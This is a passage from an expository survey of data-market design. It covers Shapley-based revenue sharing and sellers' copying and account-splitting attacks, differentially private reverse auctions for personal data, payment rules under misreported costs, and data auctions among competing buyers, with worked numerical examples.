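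The proof has three assumptions: higher bids never get less accuracy, bids have an upper limit, and a small change in price causes only a small change in revenue. The operator also needs to know N in advance to choose the step size and the spacing of the candidate prices. All-or-nothing pricing violates the third assumption, because revenue from the buyer in the example drops from 30 to 0 as the price rises past 3. The operator could still learn all-or-nothing prices, though, because a candidate price slightly below the best one would keep all the same buyers and lose little revenue. The third assumption is therefore not a strong argument for degrading data.

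The bound compares the operator's revenue only with that of the best fixed price under the same degrading rule. If every buyer had a value of 3, the operator would learn to earn 15 from each, half of what it could earn with an all-or-nothing price. The model also assumes each buyer comes only once, because a returning buyer could bid low to bring down later prices. It leaves out any effect of one buyer's purchase on another, which Agarwal and Dahleh studied in later work with other co-authors.

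One price covers every dataset because learning a separate price for each would take far too much computation. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* shows that finding good separate prices is hard even for an operator that knows every buyer's values. In that paper's model, buyers have limited budgets and can purchase any fraction of a dataset. At least one revenue-maximising set of prices always sets each dataset's price equal to some buyer's value for it, so the operator could in principle try every combination of those values. With 10 buyers and 20 datasets, however, there are up to 10²⁰ combinations. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the maximum revenue in general, unless P = NP. It gives one algorithm that guarantees half the maximum when datasets arrive one at a time, and another that guarantees about 63% when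 they are all available at the start. Letting sellers choose their own prices does not remove the difficulty, because even finding one seller's best response to the others' pricing is NP-hard, according to *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets*.

### Dividing the revenue

The buyer makes a single payment, which the operator must divide among the sellers. Paying each seller for the accuracy the model would lose without that seller's data does not work when datasets overlap. Two sellers with identical data would both get nothing, because either one's data could replace the other's.

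Agarwal and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine adding the sellers' data one seller at a time and noting how much each addition improves accuracy. A seller's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders. With M sellers, seller m gets

ψ(m) = Σ_T [|T|!(M − |T| − 1)!/M!] · (G(T ∪ m) − G(T)),

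where T runs over all groups of the other sellers, |T| is the size of the group, and G(T) is the accuracy gain from its data. Scaled to add up to 1, these values give the sellers' shares of the payment.

An exact calculation involves 2ᴹ groups of sellers, so Agarwal and colleagues average over random orderings of them. By their formula, estimating every value to within 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 74,000 orderings for 100 sellers. Each ordering requires training models on different sets of data, though the operator can do this after the sale.

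Sellers can exploit this division by copying their data. Suppose sellers A and B have identical data. Only the first to join improves the model, and each is first in half of the orders, so each gets half the revenue. If A uploads its data again from a second account, there are three identical datasets, and each comes first in a third of the orders. A now gets 2/3 of the revenue and B gets 1/3, although the model is no more accurate and the buyer pays no more.

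To discourage copying, Agarwal and colleagues multiply each dataset's share by exp(−λS), where S is the sum of its similarities to all the other datasets on sale. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical data. They set λ = log 2, so each exact copy halves the share. A seller who adds one copy has two accounts at half the weight each, and a seller who adds two has three accounts at a quarter each. Copying therefore never earns a seller more, apart from small errors in estimating the Shapley values.

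The table shows how A's copying changes the shares under three rules. The third rule uses the Banzhaf value, which gives every group T the same weight, 1/2ᴹ⁻¹. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation* proposes this value for data markets.

| Rule | A's share before and after copying | B's share before and after | Unpaid before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/3 | 0, 0 |
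| Shapley value with similarity penalty | 1/4, 1/6 | 1/4, 1/12 | 1/2, 3/4 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 1/4 |

The similarity penalty leaves half of the revenue unpaid even before anyone has copied anything, because A and B happen to have the same data. The sellers never receive more than the buyer pays, so the marketplace is still weakly budget balanced, but an operator that kept the remainder would profit from attracting near-identical datasets. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, point out that the penalty also lets a seller hurt a rival by accepting a loss. In the table, A can give up 1/12 of the revenue to take 1/6 away from B, which may be worthwhile if they compete elsewhere.

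Natural similarity matters a great deal in renewable energy forecasting, for which Gonçalves, Pinson and Bessa adapted an existing auction mechanism in *Towards Data Markets in Renewable Energy Forecasting*. The same wind reaches neighbouring wind farms, so their data is correlated and they can improve each other's forecasts. A penalty on similarity would cut payments for some of the most useful data.

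### Telling copies from honest data

Agarwal and colleagues prove that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can pay out all the revenue, treat identical datasets equally and make copying unprofitable. If three honest sellers have the same data, each must get 1/3 of the revenue. Now suppose there are only two sellers, A and B, and A sells a copy through a second account. An operator that can't tell this account from a third seller must pay A 2/3 instead of 1/2. To avoid this, the operator needs a way to distinguish copies from originals or find out who owns each account.

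*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that its methods remove a seller's gain from copying their own data, but the Banzhaf value still pays people who only copy someone else's. If A's second account in the table belonged to a stranger who had copied A's data, the stranger would get 1/4 of the revenue. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) makes this objection and concludes that stopping such copiers in general remains an open problem.

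Falconer and colleagues change how the operator calculates each data series' contribution. To test how well a model performs without a series, the operator has to replace that series' values. If it infers them from the remaining series, a copy can stand in for the original and get credit for what the original contributes. Falconer and colleagues instead draw the replacements from the series' overall distribution, ignoring its correlation with the others. A series then earns money only if it has a nonzero weight in the fitted model. In a linear regression that already includes the original, a copy with added random noise gets a weight of zero, given enough data. Copying therefore doesn't increase the seller's earnings or reduce anyone else's, and the operator pays out all the revenue.

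This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the proof requires each copy to contain some noise, which makes it distinguishable from the original in the regression. With exact copies, nothing in the data determines which one should get the weight. Falconer and colleagues also warn that strongly correlated series make the payments erratic when there are few observations.

Another approach uses a version of the Shapley value that values data in the order it was produced. In experiments in *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), this version gave duplicates nothing. Under the usual Shapley value, adding one set of duplicates cut the original data's average share to a half, and a second set cut it to a third. The approach needs a trustworthy record of the order of production, since a copier would otherwise claim to have been first.

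Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, group near-duplicates and calculate Shapley values for the groups instead of the accounts. They simulated a market with eight sellers, one of whom spread near-copies over several accounts. Under the ordinary Shapley value, that seller received 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly, and with grouping it received 0.96 times. The operator has to decide how similar two items must be to count as duplicates, and no single threshold suits every kind of data. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.95 stopped the attack for images but not for news text, where 0.90 worked.

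Grouping does not stop a seller from splitting its data between accounts without copying any of it. Suppose A's and B's data are worthless separately but valuable together, so each seller gets half the payment. If A divides its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, the model now has three essential contributors, and A collects 2/3. In the simulation, splitting data three ways raised a seller's payment by about 60%, with or without grouping. A similarity test can't detect the split because the accounts' data have nothing in common. The method in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* protects honest groups from this tactic by ensuring that a group's value doesn't change when other contributors regroup, but it does not solve the copying problem. An operator that wants to prevent both splitting and copying would benefit from verifying its sellers' identities.

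### Sellers with costs

Sellers do not report what their data costs them under any of these rules. Agarwal and colleagues assume that sellers already have the data, cannot improve it and have no concerns about privacy. Under those assumptions, sellers lose nothing by taking part as long as additional data never makes predictions worse, because their Shapley payments are then never negative. But a seller with a cost of 6 and a Shapley payment of 5 would be better off staying out, and the operator cannot learn this from the bids because only buyers submit them.

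Chaintreau and colleagues add production costs to the model. The operator and the sellers respond to demand, and the sellers stop producing altogether if the cost per record is too high. Suppose n records give an accuracy of 1 − 100/n, or zero if that is negative, and each record costs 1. If the price multiplied by the number of buyers who accept it is 400, the sellers together produce 200 records in equilibrium. This gives an accuracy of 0.5 and revenue of 200, which just covers the cost. With any less demand they produce nothing, and with four times as much they produce 400 records. The model assumes the costs are known, so it does not show how to get sellers to reveal them.

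Sellers who pay to collect data may also be tempted to make it up. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, study a broker who pays contributors to sample from an unknown normal distribution and sells the results to buyers who want to know its mean. The broker adjusts the payments according to how much the contributors' reports differ. In equilibrium, the two contributors with the lowest costs collect all the data and report it honestly. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy also prove that no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy here, except in trivial cases. This is unsurprising, since comparing two reports exposes a false one only if the other is honest.

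### A minimum payment for each seller

An operator that picks datasets for each buyer can also leave some sellers with nothing. Suppose three sellers have equally good data and any one dataset is enough. Buyers pay the same whether the operator always uses the first seller's data or rotates among the three, but if it always uses the first, the other two earn nothing. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar avoid this problem by training every model on all the data on sale.

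Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026), in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, give each seller j a minimum payment τⱼ and look for the allocation that earns the most revenue while meeting every minimum. They prove that this problem is NP-hard even if all buyers are of one type and all sellers have the same minimum. If a dataset adds less the more data a buyer already has, an efficient algorithm can earn at least 1/η of the best possible revenue and pay each seller j at least τⱼ/η, where η grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sellers.

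If η were 5, a seller with a minimum of 100 would be guaranteed only 20, which is too little if the minimum was meant to cover its costs. The result also excludes datasets that are more useful together than separately, such as customers' ages and their purchases when a model needs both. The algorithm takes the minimum payments and the buyers' values as given, and Joseph and colleagues leave open how to get honest reports of either. A seller who could name its own minimum would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

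## Sellers bid to supply private data: Ghosh and Roth's reverse auctions

Reverse auctions can account for the sellers' costs that Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar leave out. Ghosh and Roth (2011), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, designed two such auctions for people whose only cost is a loss of privacy. In their model, each of n people has a private answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether they have a certain disease, recorded as 1 or 0. A researcher wants to know how many of the answers are 1s. A hospital already holds the answers, so people can lie about their price but not about their data.

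### Buying a little privacy from many people

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A calculation is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record never multiplies the probability of any result by more than e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. The same limit applies to the probability of any consequence of the result. If ε is 0.01 and a person has a 10% chance that an insurer will turn them down, using their record can raise that chance to at most about 10.1%.

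To make a count differentially private, a researcher can add random noise of typical size 1/ε. Less noise means a larger ε and less privacy. Ghosh and Roth write a person's cost as c(vᵢ, ε), which rises with ε and with a number vᵢ that only the person knows. The simplest version is vᵢ·ε, so someone with vᵢ = 4 needs a payment of at least 2 to accept ε = 1/2.

Suppose the researcher buys ε = 1/(αn) from a fraction 1 − α of n people and nothing from the rest. The researcher counts the sellers whose bit is 1, adds αn/2 as a guess for the other αn people, and adds noise with a typical size of αn. The guess is off by at most αn/2 and the noise is within 1.1αn two times out of three, so the total error is within 1.6αn at least two times out of three. With 1,000 people and α = 0.1, the researcher buys ε = 0.01 from 900 people, and the error is usually at most 160.

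Ghosh and Roth prove that no other purchase does much better. To bring the error below αn/4, or 25 in this example, the researcher must buy at least ε = 0.01 of privacy from at least 900 people. Suppose instead that more than 100 people each lost less than 0.01. At least 50 of them would have the same answer. Flipping those 50 answers would change the true count by 50, but would multiply the probability of any result by no less than e^(−0.5), or about 0.6. A method that landed within 25 of the old count two-thirds of the time would still land there more than 40% of the time, so it could not also land within 25 of the new count two-thirds of the time. Interviewing a small random sample doesn't avoid this, because everyone with a chance of selection loses some privacy.

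The researcher is therefore buying identical units from many sellers, a problem that auction theory already covers. The method also limits selection bias. The cheapest sellers may differ from everyone else, but the error bound holds even if everyone left out has the same answer.

### Fixed accuracy or fixed budget

The accuracy the researcher needs determines the number of sellers, k, and the privacy loss of each, 1/(n − k), where n is the number of people. Ghosh and Roth then use a VCG auction, in which the researcher buys from the k people with the lowest costs and pays each of them the (k + 1)th lowest cost. Suppose five people have privacy costs v of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 per unit of ε, and the researcher needs three sellers. Each seller loses 1/2, so the five people's costs are 0.5, 1, 2, 3.5 and 6. The three winners get 3.5 each, for a total of 10.5. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy,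 and no honest bidder who sells is paid less than their cost. Ghosh and Roth prove that no other truthful and individually rational auction that guarantees k purchases at one common price can cost the researcher less.

A researcher with a fixed grant has a different problem, for which they propose FairQuery. It ranks people by v and finds the largest k for which

c(vₖ, 1/(n − k)) ≤ B/k,

where B is the budget. It then pays each of the k cheapest sellers the smaller of B/k and c(vₖ₊₁, 1/(n − k)). With the same five people and a budget of 6, the calculation runs as follows.

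| Sellers | Privacy loss of each | Cost to the most expensive seller | Equal share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 1.5 |

Buying from all five would leave no room for noise, so FairQuery picks three. The next person's cost would be 7 × 1/2 = 3.5, which is more than 2, so each seller gets 2 and the researcher spends exactly 6. Each extra seller strains the budget twice, by reducing everyone's share and by increasing everyone's privacy loss. (With only five people, noise of typical size 2 would make the count useless. The example only shows how the rule works.)

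Bidding honestly is again a dominant strategy. If the person with cost 4 claimed 5, their cost at k = 3 would appear to be 2.5, and FairQuery would buy from only the other two. The person with cost 7 could win by claiming 3, but would be paid 2 for a privacy loss that costs them 3.5.

Both auctions buy the same privacy from the same three people, but the researcher pays 3.5 under VCG and 2 under FairQuery. Under VCG the researcher has committed to buying from three people, so the person with cost 4 could have asked for as much as 7. Under FairQuery the researcher would accept a less accurate answer rather than pay more. Ghosh and Roth prove that FairQuery gets the best accuracy the budget allows among truthful, individually rational auctions that buy the same amount of privacy from every seller at the same price.

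Both guarantees assume that people know exactly what they lose. Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, point out that differential privacy gives only an upper limit on the harm, and that truthfulness fails if vᵢ·ε is only an upper limit too. Suppose the person with cost 7 would lose at most 3.5 but actually loses 1. They would do better to claim 3 and collect 2.

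### When the bid itself reveals something

Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who visits an oncologist and then asks much more for her medical data. Her bid suggests a diagnosis even if the researcher never buys her record. The auctions above pay people for the use of their data but not for what their bids reveal.

Ghosh and Roth prove that if privacy costs can be arbitrarily high and the bids also need protection, no individually rational mechanism that asks people for their costs can guarantee an error below n/2. A researcher can guarantee an error of at most n/2 without buying any data by always answering n/2.

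The proof starts from the fact that any better estimate requires privacy losses that add up, over everyone, to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If everyone's v is a million, the researcher must pay at least about 288,000. But the researcher sees the total payment, so it must also be differentially private. A payment that never occurs with one set of bids can then never occur with any other, so the total must be at least about 288,000 even if everyone's v is 1. The same argument works for a billion or any larger number, so no finite payment is possible.

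The theorem doesn't apply if v is capped. But people with costs above the cap would then stay out, and they may be the people who have the disease.

Hiding the payments does not help either. If nobody else could see them, the researcher could pay people whatever cost they reported, but then everyone would exaggerate. Nissim and colleagues prove that requiring truthfulness, even just from people who don't care about privacy, rules out every useful mechanism. They start with n people who all have the answer 0 and don't care about privacy, then change one person's answer to 1 and make that person's privacy cost enormous. A truthful auction can't pay this person more than it would pay an indifferent person with the same answer, because the indifferent person would then claim the enormous cost too. Such a payment can't compensate for any noticeable loss of privacy, so the published result can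 hardly depend on this person. They then set the person's cost back to zero and repeat the process with the next person. After 2n changes everyone's answer is 1, but each change has moved the probability of any result by less than 1/(6n), for a total below 1/3. The auction therefore can't reliably tell a population of zeros from a population of ones, even though nobody in either population cares about privacy.

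### Three ways around the impossibility

Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, assume that the buyer knows how costs are distributed among people with each answer. In their example, the database records whether a car has been in an accident, and owners of damaged cars have more to lose. Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 10 for undamaged cars and between 0 and 40 for damaged ones. The buyer offers everyone the same contract, which pays an average of 5ε for an undamaged car and 20ε for a damaged one. Half of each group accepts, so accepting reveals nothing about the car. The buyer counts the damaged cars among those who accept, adds noise, and doubles the result.

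The size of a payment would still reveal the answer, so Fleischer and Lyu add noise to the payments too. The noise is typically about 15, the difference between 20 and 5, however small ε is. With ε = 0.1, an owner of a damaged car would get 2 on average but would end up owing money about 44% of the time. The contract is individually rational only in expectation, and few people would probably sign it. If the buyer is wrong about the distributions, the two groups accept at different rates, which biases the count and means that accepting again reveals something about a person's answer.

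Ligett and Roth's *Take it or Leave it* (2012) does not require this knowledge. A surveyor offers a price to a group of random passers-by. If too few accept, the surveyor raises the price by a fixed percentage and tries a new group. Once nearly everyone in a group accepts, the surveyor estimates the statistic from that group alone. To keep the error within 10 percentage points two-thirds of the time, the first group needs 10,000 people and about 98.75% of a group must accept, though Ligett and Roth did not try to keep these numbers low.

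Passers-by can refuse to sell, but they can't avoid being asked. Refusing may reveal something about them, and the surveyor doesn't pay them for that, so some people may end up worse off than if they had stayed at home. Truthfulness is also weaker. People will accept any offer that covers their full cost, but they may also accept some offers that don't, because refusing has a cost too.

Nissim and colleagues propose a solution for data in which one answer is more sensitive than the other, such as HIV status. They assume that people with the sensitive answer tend to have higher privacy costs, and that people mind revealing their costs only because of what this suggests about their answer. The buyer offers everyone an equal share of the budget. Anyone whose cost is too high for that share gets nothing, and the buyer records their answer as 0.

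With 1,000 people, a budget of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the buyer pays 1 to everyone who reports a v of 5 or less. A person with HIV and a v of 50 gets no money but loses no privacy, because the count treats them as if they didn't have HIV. The auction is individually rational for everyone and truthful for people with v up to 5, but the count comes out too low. If 40 people with HIV have a v above 5, the count leaves out all 40, and it also contains noise with a typical size of 10.

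### Fixed privacy demands and known cost distributions

In Ghosh and Roth's model, people would sell their data for almost nothing if the buyer added enough noise. *Selling Data at an Auction under Privacy Constraints* (Zhang, Beltran and Liu, 2020) instead assumes that each person has a fixed price and a fixed limit on ε. They charge the same price for any ε up to the limit and won't sell above it. The paper's auction, SingleMindedQuery, is the knapsack design mentioned earlier whose capacity is the buyer's budget. Each person is an item whose weight is their price and whose value is their limit on ε, because a higher limit allows a more accurate result.

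The buyer knows the distribution F of people's prices but not each person's price. It calculates thresholds tᵢ, one for each person, that maximise the expected amount of privacy purchased, Σ εᵢF(tᵢ), while keeping expected spending, Σ tᵢF(tᵢ), equal to the budget. It then buys from everyone who asks for no more than their threshold, and pays each of them that threshold.

If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the thresholds are proportional to the limits, as long as none exceeds 1. With a budget of 1 and two people whose limits are 0.6 and 0.8, the thresholds are also 0.6 and 0.8. They sell with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, so expected spending is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. But there is a 48% chance that both sell, in which case the buyer owes 1.4.

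| | FairQuery | SingleMindedQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost | Rises with ε | Fixed, up to the seller's limit on ε |
| Privacy loss | Same for every seller | Up to each seller's own limit |
| Payment | Same for every seller | Higher for sellers with higher limits |
| Buyer's knowledge of costs | How they depend on v and ε | Their distribution |
| Budget | Holds every time | Holds on average |

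Zhang, Beltran and Liu cite a general result that the buyer can rearrange the payments to stay within the budget every time while buying from the same people. One way is to reduce each person's payment when the other receives more than that other person's average, and raise it when the other receives less. If only the person with the limit of 0.8 sold, the other would then have to pay 0.16 despite selling nothing. With the original thresholds, no bid affects any price, so honesty is a dominant strategy and nobody loses. After the change, both properties hold only in expectation.

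The design also assumes that prices are unrelated to the data, which rules out Alice's case, and that people state their privacy limits honestly. Someone with a negotiable limit could claim a higher one to get a better price.

Zhang, Beltran and Liu compared FairQuery and SingleMindedQuery on records of 32,561 adults, 12,084 households and 6,040 film viewers, with randomly generated prices and privacy limits. SingleMindedQuery gave much more accurate counts and medians across 500 trials per setting, but the experiment doesn't settle which auction is more accurate. They describe FairQuery as choosing the largest k for which k·vₖ ≤ B, whereas the original rule with linear costs is k·vₖ ≤ B(n − k). In the five-person example, their version would buy from two people instead of three. For the 32,561 adults, with the smallest budget and prices unrelated to limits, it would raise the typical size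 of the noise from about 400 to about 25,000. The original rule isn't a fair comparison either, because it would pay people about 0.1 each when their average price is 0.5, and most would refuse.

Other designs also rely on a known cost distribution. The survey by Zhang and colleagues traces the problem of buying individuals' data on a budget to Roth and Schoenebeck. Roth and Schoenebeck's auction minimises the variance of an estimate when each person has a fixed cost of taking part. Later researchers have trained neural networks to find privacy auctions for a given distribution.

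Buying is simpler when sellers offer interchangeable samples instead of records about themselves, because the buyer doesn't need most of the population. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) adapts Myerson's revenue-maximising method to such samples. The buyer replaces each seller's cost c with a virtual cost, c + F(c)/f(c), where F and f are the cumulative distribution and density of costs. The added term reflects the extra payment needed to keep sellers honest. The buyer chooses the seller with the lowest product of virtual cost and expected variance. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the virtual cost is 2c, so a seller with cost 5 and variance 1 scores 10 and beats one with cost 3 and variance 2, who scores 12. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), sellers privately know both their cost and their variance, so the auction has to elicit two numbers from each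 seller.

Sellers may also invent data when no hospital can vouch for it. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) proposes dividing a budget B among m sellers so that each gets at most B/m, and less if their data scores badly on a statistical test. The paper calls this scheme truthful, but the term refers to honesty about data, not costs. The paper also calls it individually rational because payments are never negative, but a seller with a cost of 5 and a payment of 3 would still lose 2.

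### Why paying for contribution rewards false costs

Many data markets pay sellers according to how much their data contributes. In *ARETE*, by Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2019), for instance, people who supply sensor readings receive a fixed reward plus a share of revenue based on the Shapley value. They don't report their costs, so they can't misreport them. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, study what happens when a platform uses reported costs to decide whose data to buy but still pays sellers according to their data's contribution.

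Suppose two sellers have identical data that a buyer values at 10. Supplying it costs one seller 2 and the other 3. The platform buys from whoever reports the lower cost. The table shows the results for the seller with cost 2 when the other seller reports its cost honestly.

| Payment rule | Paid if honest | Profit if honest | Paid if it reports 4 | Profit if it reports 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
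| Shapley value | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Myerson payment | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out pays a seller only what the buyer would lose without that seller's data, so sellers with identical data again get nothing. The Shapley value splits the 10 equally, no matter whose data the platform uses. Under both rules, the cheaper seller therefore gains by overstating its cost so that the platform uses the more expensive seller's data instead.

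Fan and colleagues show that the problem is more general. When a seller changes its reported cost, the platform also changes how much it buys from others. VCG charges the seller for the resulting change in the others' costs, but leave-one-out doesn't, so a seller may gain by overstating or understating its cost, depending on the market.

If f(c) is the amount a seller supplies when it reports a cost of c per unit, and a higher report never increases that amount, the Myerson payment is

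P(c) = c·f(c) + ∫_c^∞ f(z) dz.

Fan and colleagues prove that no truthful and individually rational rule pays sellers less than the Myerson payment for the same allocation. Truthfulness determines how the payment must change with the reported cost, which leaves only a constant to choose. A seller whose cost is too high to sell anything must not lose money, so the constant can't be negative, and the Myerson payment sets it to zero. They also prove that VCG pays the same amount when the platform can choose any quantities. The two payments also agree when quantities are constrained, as long as the platform could do without the seller, because each seller has only one private number.

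In Fan and colleagues' main simulation, one buyer estimates an average by combining the estimates of three sellers. Each seller's cost is its private cost factor times the square of the weight given to its estimate. They set one seller's true factor to 5 and varied that seller's report while holding the others' fixed. The seller earned most by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under the Shapley value. They report the resulting inefficiency as welfare ratios of 1.02 and 1.08. Because honest reports maximise welfare, ratios above 1 make sense only for social cost (the buyer's error plus the sellers' costs), which misreporting would then raise by 2% and 8%. The formula they print for the 2% uses a report of 6 instead of 9, so the real loss under leave-one-out may be larger.

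In a second simulation, one buyer chooses what share of a language model's training data to take from each seller. Fan and colleagues estimated the model's error from a formula with randomly chosen parameters rather than training it. They used this simulated market to compare the truthful payment rules.

They assume that the platform knows what data is worth to buyers, and prove an impossibility result similar to Myerson and Satterthwaite's for the case where buyers' values are private too. Even when the platform knows these values, buyers may be unwilling to cover the truthful payments. Fan and colleagues show that several buyers can share the bill without any of them losing if each additional dataset is worth less than the one before. They leave open the case where datasets complement each other. Suppose customers' ages and purchases are worth 10 together but nothing separately, and supplying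 them costs 2 and 3. The Myerson payments are then 7 and 8, so a buyer would have to pay 15 for data worth 10.

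## Buyers who compete with each other: auctions with externalities

The designs so far assume that buyers do not care who else gets the data, but competitors usually do. A supermarket that learns which customers are about to leave can send them discounts. If a rival chain buys the same list and sends its own discounts, the list is worth much less to the first supermarket. Economists call this loss a negative externality. Copies still cost nothing to make, but giving one to every buyer can reduce the data's total value to buyers, so even a seller who cares only about welfare may have to turn some away.

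The seller can be a competitor too. *Data as Commodity* (2025) models a seller who bets on the same events as the buyer, so selling the data means giving up an advantage. When the two compete, the seller can't earn enough from the sale to cover that loss. The auctions below avoid this problem by assuming that the seller doesn't compete in the buyers' market.

### Buyers who name their rivals

*Strategy-Proof Data Auctions with Negative Externalities* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) describes an auction in which each buyer reports who its competitors are, how many of them it can tolerate having the data, and how much the data is worth to it. That value drops to zero if more competitors than that get the data.

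Suppose A values a dataset at 10, but only if B lacks it. B values it at 7 and C at 5, regardless of who else has it. Giving everyone a copy produces welfare of 12, because A's copy is worthless if B has one too. Selling only to A and C produces the maximum welfare, 15. Under VCG, A pays 7, because the other two would get a total of 12 without A but get only 5 with A. C pays nothing, because its copy doesn't reduce the dataset's value to anyone else. The seller therefore earns 7, whereas it earned nothing under VCG when buyers did not compete.

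With three buyers, the auctioneer can simply check every combination. Wang and colleagues also give a fast method for markets where everybody competes with everybody else. For each possible number of winners m, the auctioneer takes the m highest bidders who can tolerate m − 1 rivals, and then it picks the m with the highest total. Take four such buyers:

| Buyer | Value | Rivals it tolerates | Result | VCG payment |
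|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Loses | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | Wins | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | Wins | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | Loses | 0 |

One winner gives a total of at most 10, and two give 8 + 6 = 14. Only buyers 3 and 4 can tolerate two rivals, so a search for three winners finds only those two, for a total of 11. The data would be worth nothing to any buyer if all four had it.

### When some buyers compete and others do not

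When each firm competes with only some of the others, as in most markets, finding the best set of winners is NP-hard. For example, if no firm tolerates a rival among the winners, the auctioneer has to find the most valuable group in which no two firms compete, a classic hard problem on networks. Wang and colleagues add that even getting close to the optimum is hard in general.

They therefore replace VCG with a greedy rule. The auctioneer goes through the buyers from the highest value to the lowest and accepts each one unless that would break the buyer's own limit or the limit of a buyer already accepted. Winners pay their critical values. In the example with A, B and C, this gives the same result as VCG. A is accepted first, B is rejected because it would break A's limit, and C is accepted. A pays 7 because, with a lower bid, it would come after B and be rejected, as its rival would already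 have been accepted.

The greedy rule can also produce far less than the maximum welfare. Suppose a national chain values the data at 10 and competes with three local shops, which value it at 9 each and do not compete with one another. No buyer will accept a competitor also having the data. The greedy rule sells to the chain for 9 and produces welfare of 10, while selling to the three shops would produce 27. Wang and colleagues guarantee at least 1/d of the maximum welfare, where d is the largest number of competitors that any buyer has. Here d is 3, so the guarantee is 9. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues credit the design with maximum welfare, but that applies only to the version in which all buyers compete with one another.

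Combining VCG payments with greedy selection of winners can reward lying. If one shop claimed a value of 11, the greedy rule would accept it, reject the chain and then accept the other two shops. The other buyers' total value would rise from 10 to 18, so the shop would receive 8 under the VCG formula. Under critical-value pricing, it would pay 10 for data it values at 9.

### Lying about rivals

Under either of these rules, a buyer gains nothing by lying about its competitors, as long as the model describes its interests correctly and the buyer bids only once. If A doesn't mention B, all three buyers get the data. A pays nothing, but its copy is worthless, so it loses the gain of 3 it would have made by telling the truth. If A falsely names C as well, selling to B and C becomes better than selling to A alone, and A gets nothing.

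Now suppose A opens a second account under another name, bids 10 from it as well, and again lists B as an intolerable rival. Both accounts win along with C, and neither account pays anything, since the other would have kept B out anyway. The seller's revenue falls from 7 to 0. This trick is particularly easy with data because a seller can always supply the extra copy. An auctioneer would have to verify who the bidders are and whether they compete with the firms they name.

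The auction also stops being truthful if losing it harms a buyer. This model leaves out such harm by assuming that losers always end up with zero. Suppose B would lose customers worth 4 if A had the data. If B honestly bids 7, A wins and B ends up with −4. If B bids 11 instead, selling to B and C appears to be worth 16, so B wins and pays 10. B then ends up with 7 − 10 = −3, which is better than −4. B has no honest way to report the 4, because bids cover only what the data is worth to a buyer who gets it.

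### Paying to keep data from a rival

Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities*, let buyers report this kind of harm. As in the earlier marketplace for predictions, a buyer's value depends on the accuracy it gains. Buyer i's value for an allocation is

vᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ηᵢⱼxⱼ,

where xᵢ is its own gain in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ηᵢⱼ is what it loses if buyer j gets all the data. The losses add up, and buyer i suffers them whether or not it has the data itself. Neither model covers the other. Wang and colleagues can describe a firm that tolerates two rivals but not three, which an additive model cannot, since each rival there does its own fixed amount of damage.

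To find the efficient allocation, the seller adds up the losses that the other buyers would suffer if buyer i had the data. Buyer i gets all the data if vᵢ is at least that total, and none otherwise. Suppose A values the data at 10 and would lose 9 if B had it, while B values it at 7 and would lose 4 if A had it. A gets the data because its value of 10 exceeds B's loss of 4, but B gets none because its value of 7 is less than A's loss of 9.

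Under VCG, A pays 11 for data that it values at 10. The price is the sum of the harm to B (4) and the value that B would have got from its own copy (7). A ends up with −1, but it would have lost 9 if it had stayed out, because B would have got the data. B pays nothing and ends up with −4, the same as if it had stayed out. The auction is individually rational in the sense that neither firm gains by staying out. But the simpler condition uᵢ ≥ 0 fails, because both firms end up worse off than if the data had not been for sale.

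To raise more revenue, a seller can exploit this further by threatening to give the data to all of a firm's rivals if that firm refuses to take part. Agarwal and colleagues work out the maximum revenue when the harms are public and only the values are private. The table applies their formula to a buyer whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Harm this buyer's copy would do to others | Chance it gets the data | Expected payment from the buyer | Expected payments from its rivals | Total |
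|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 0% | 0 | 12 | 12 |

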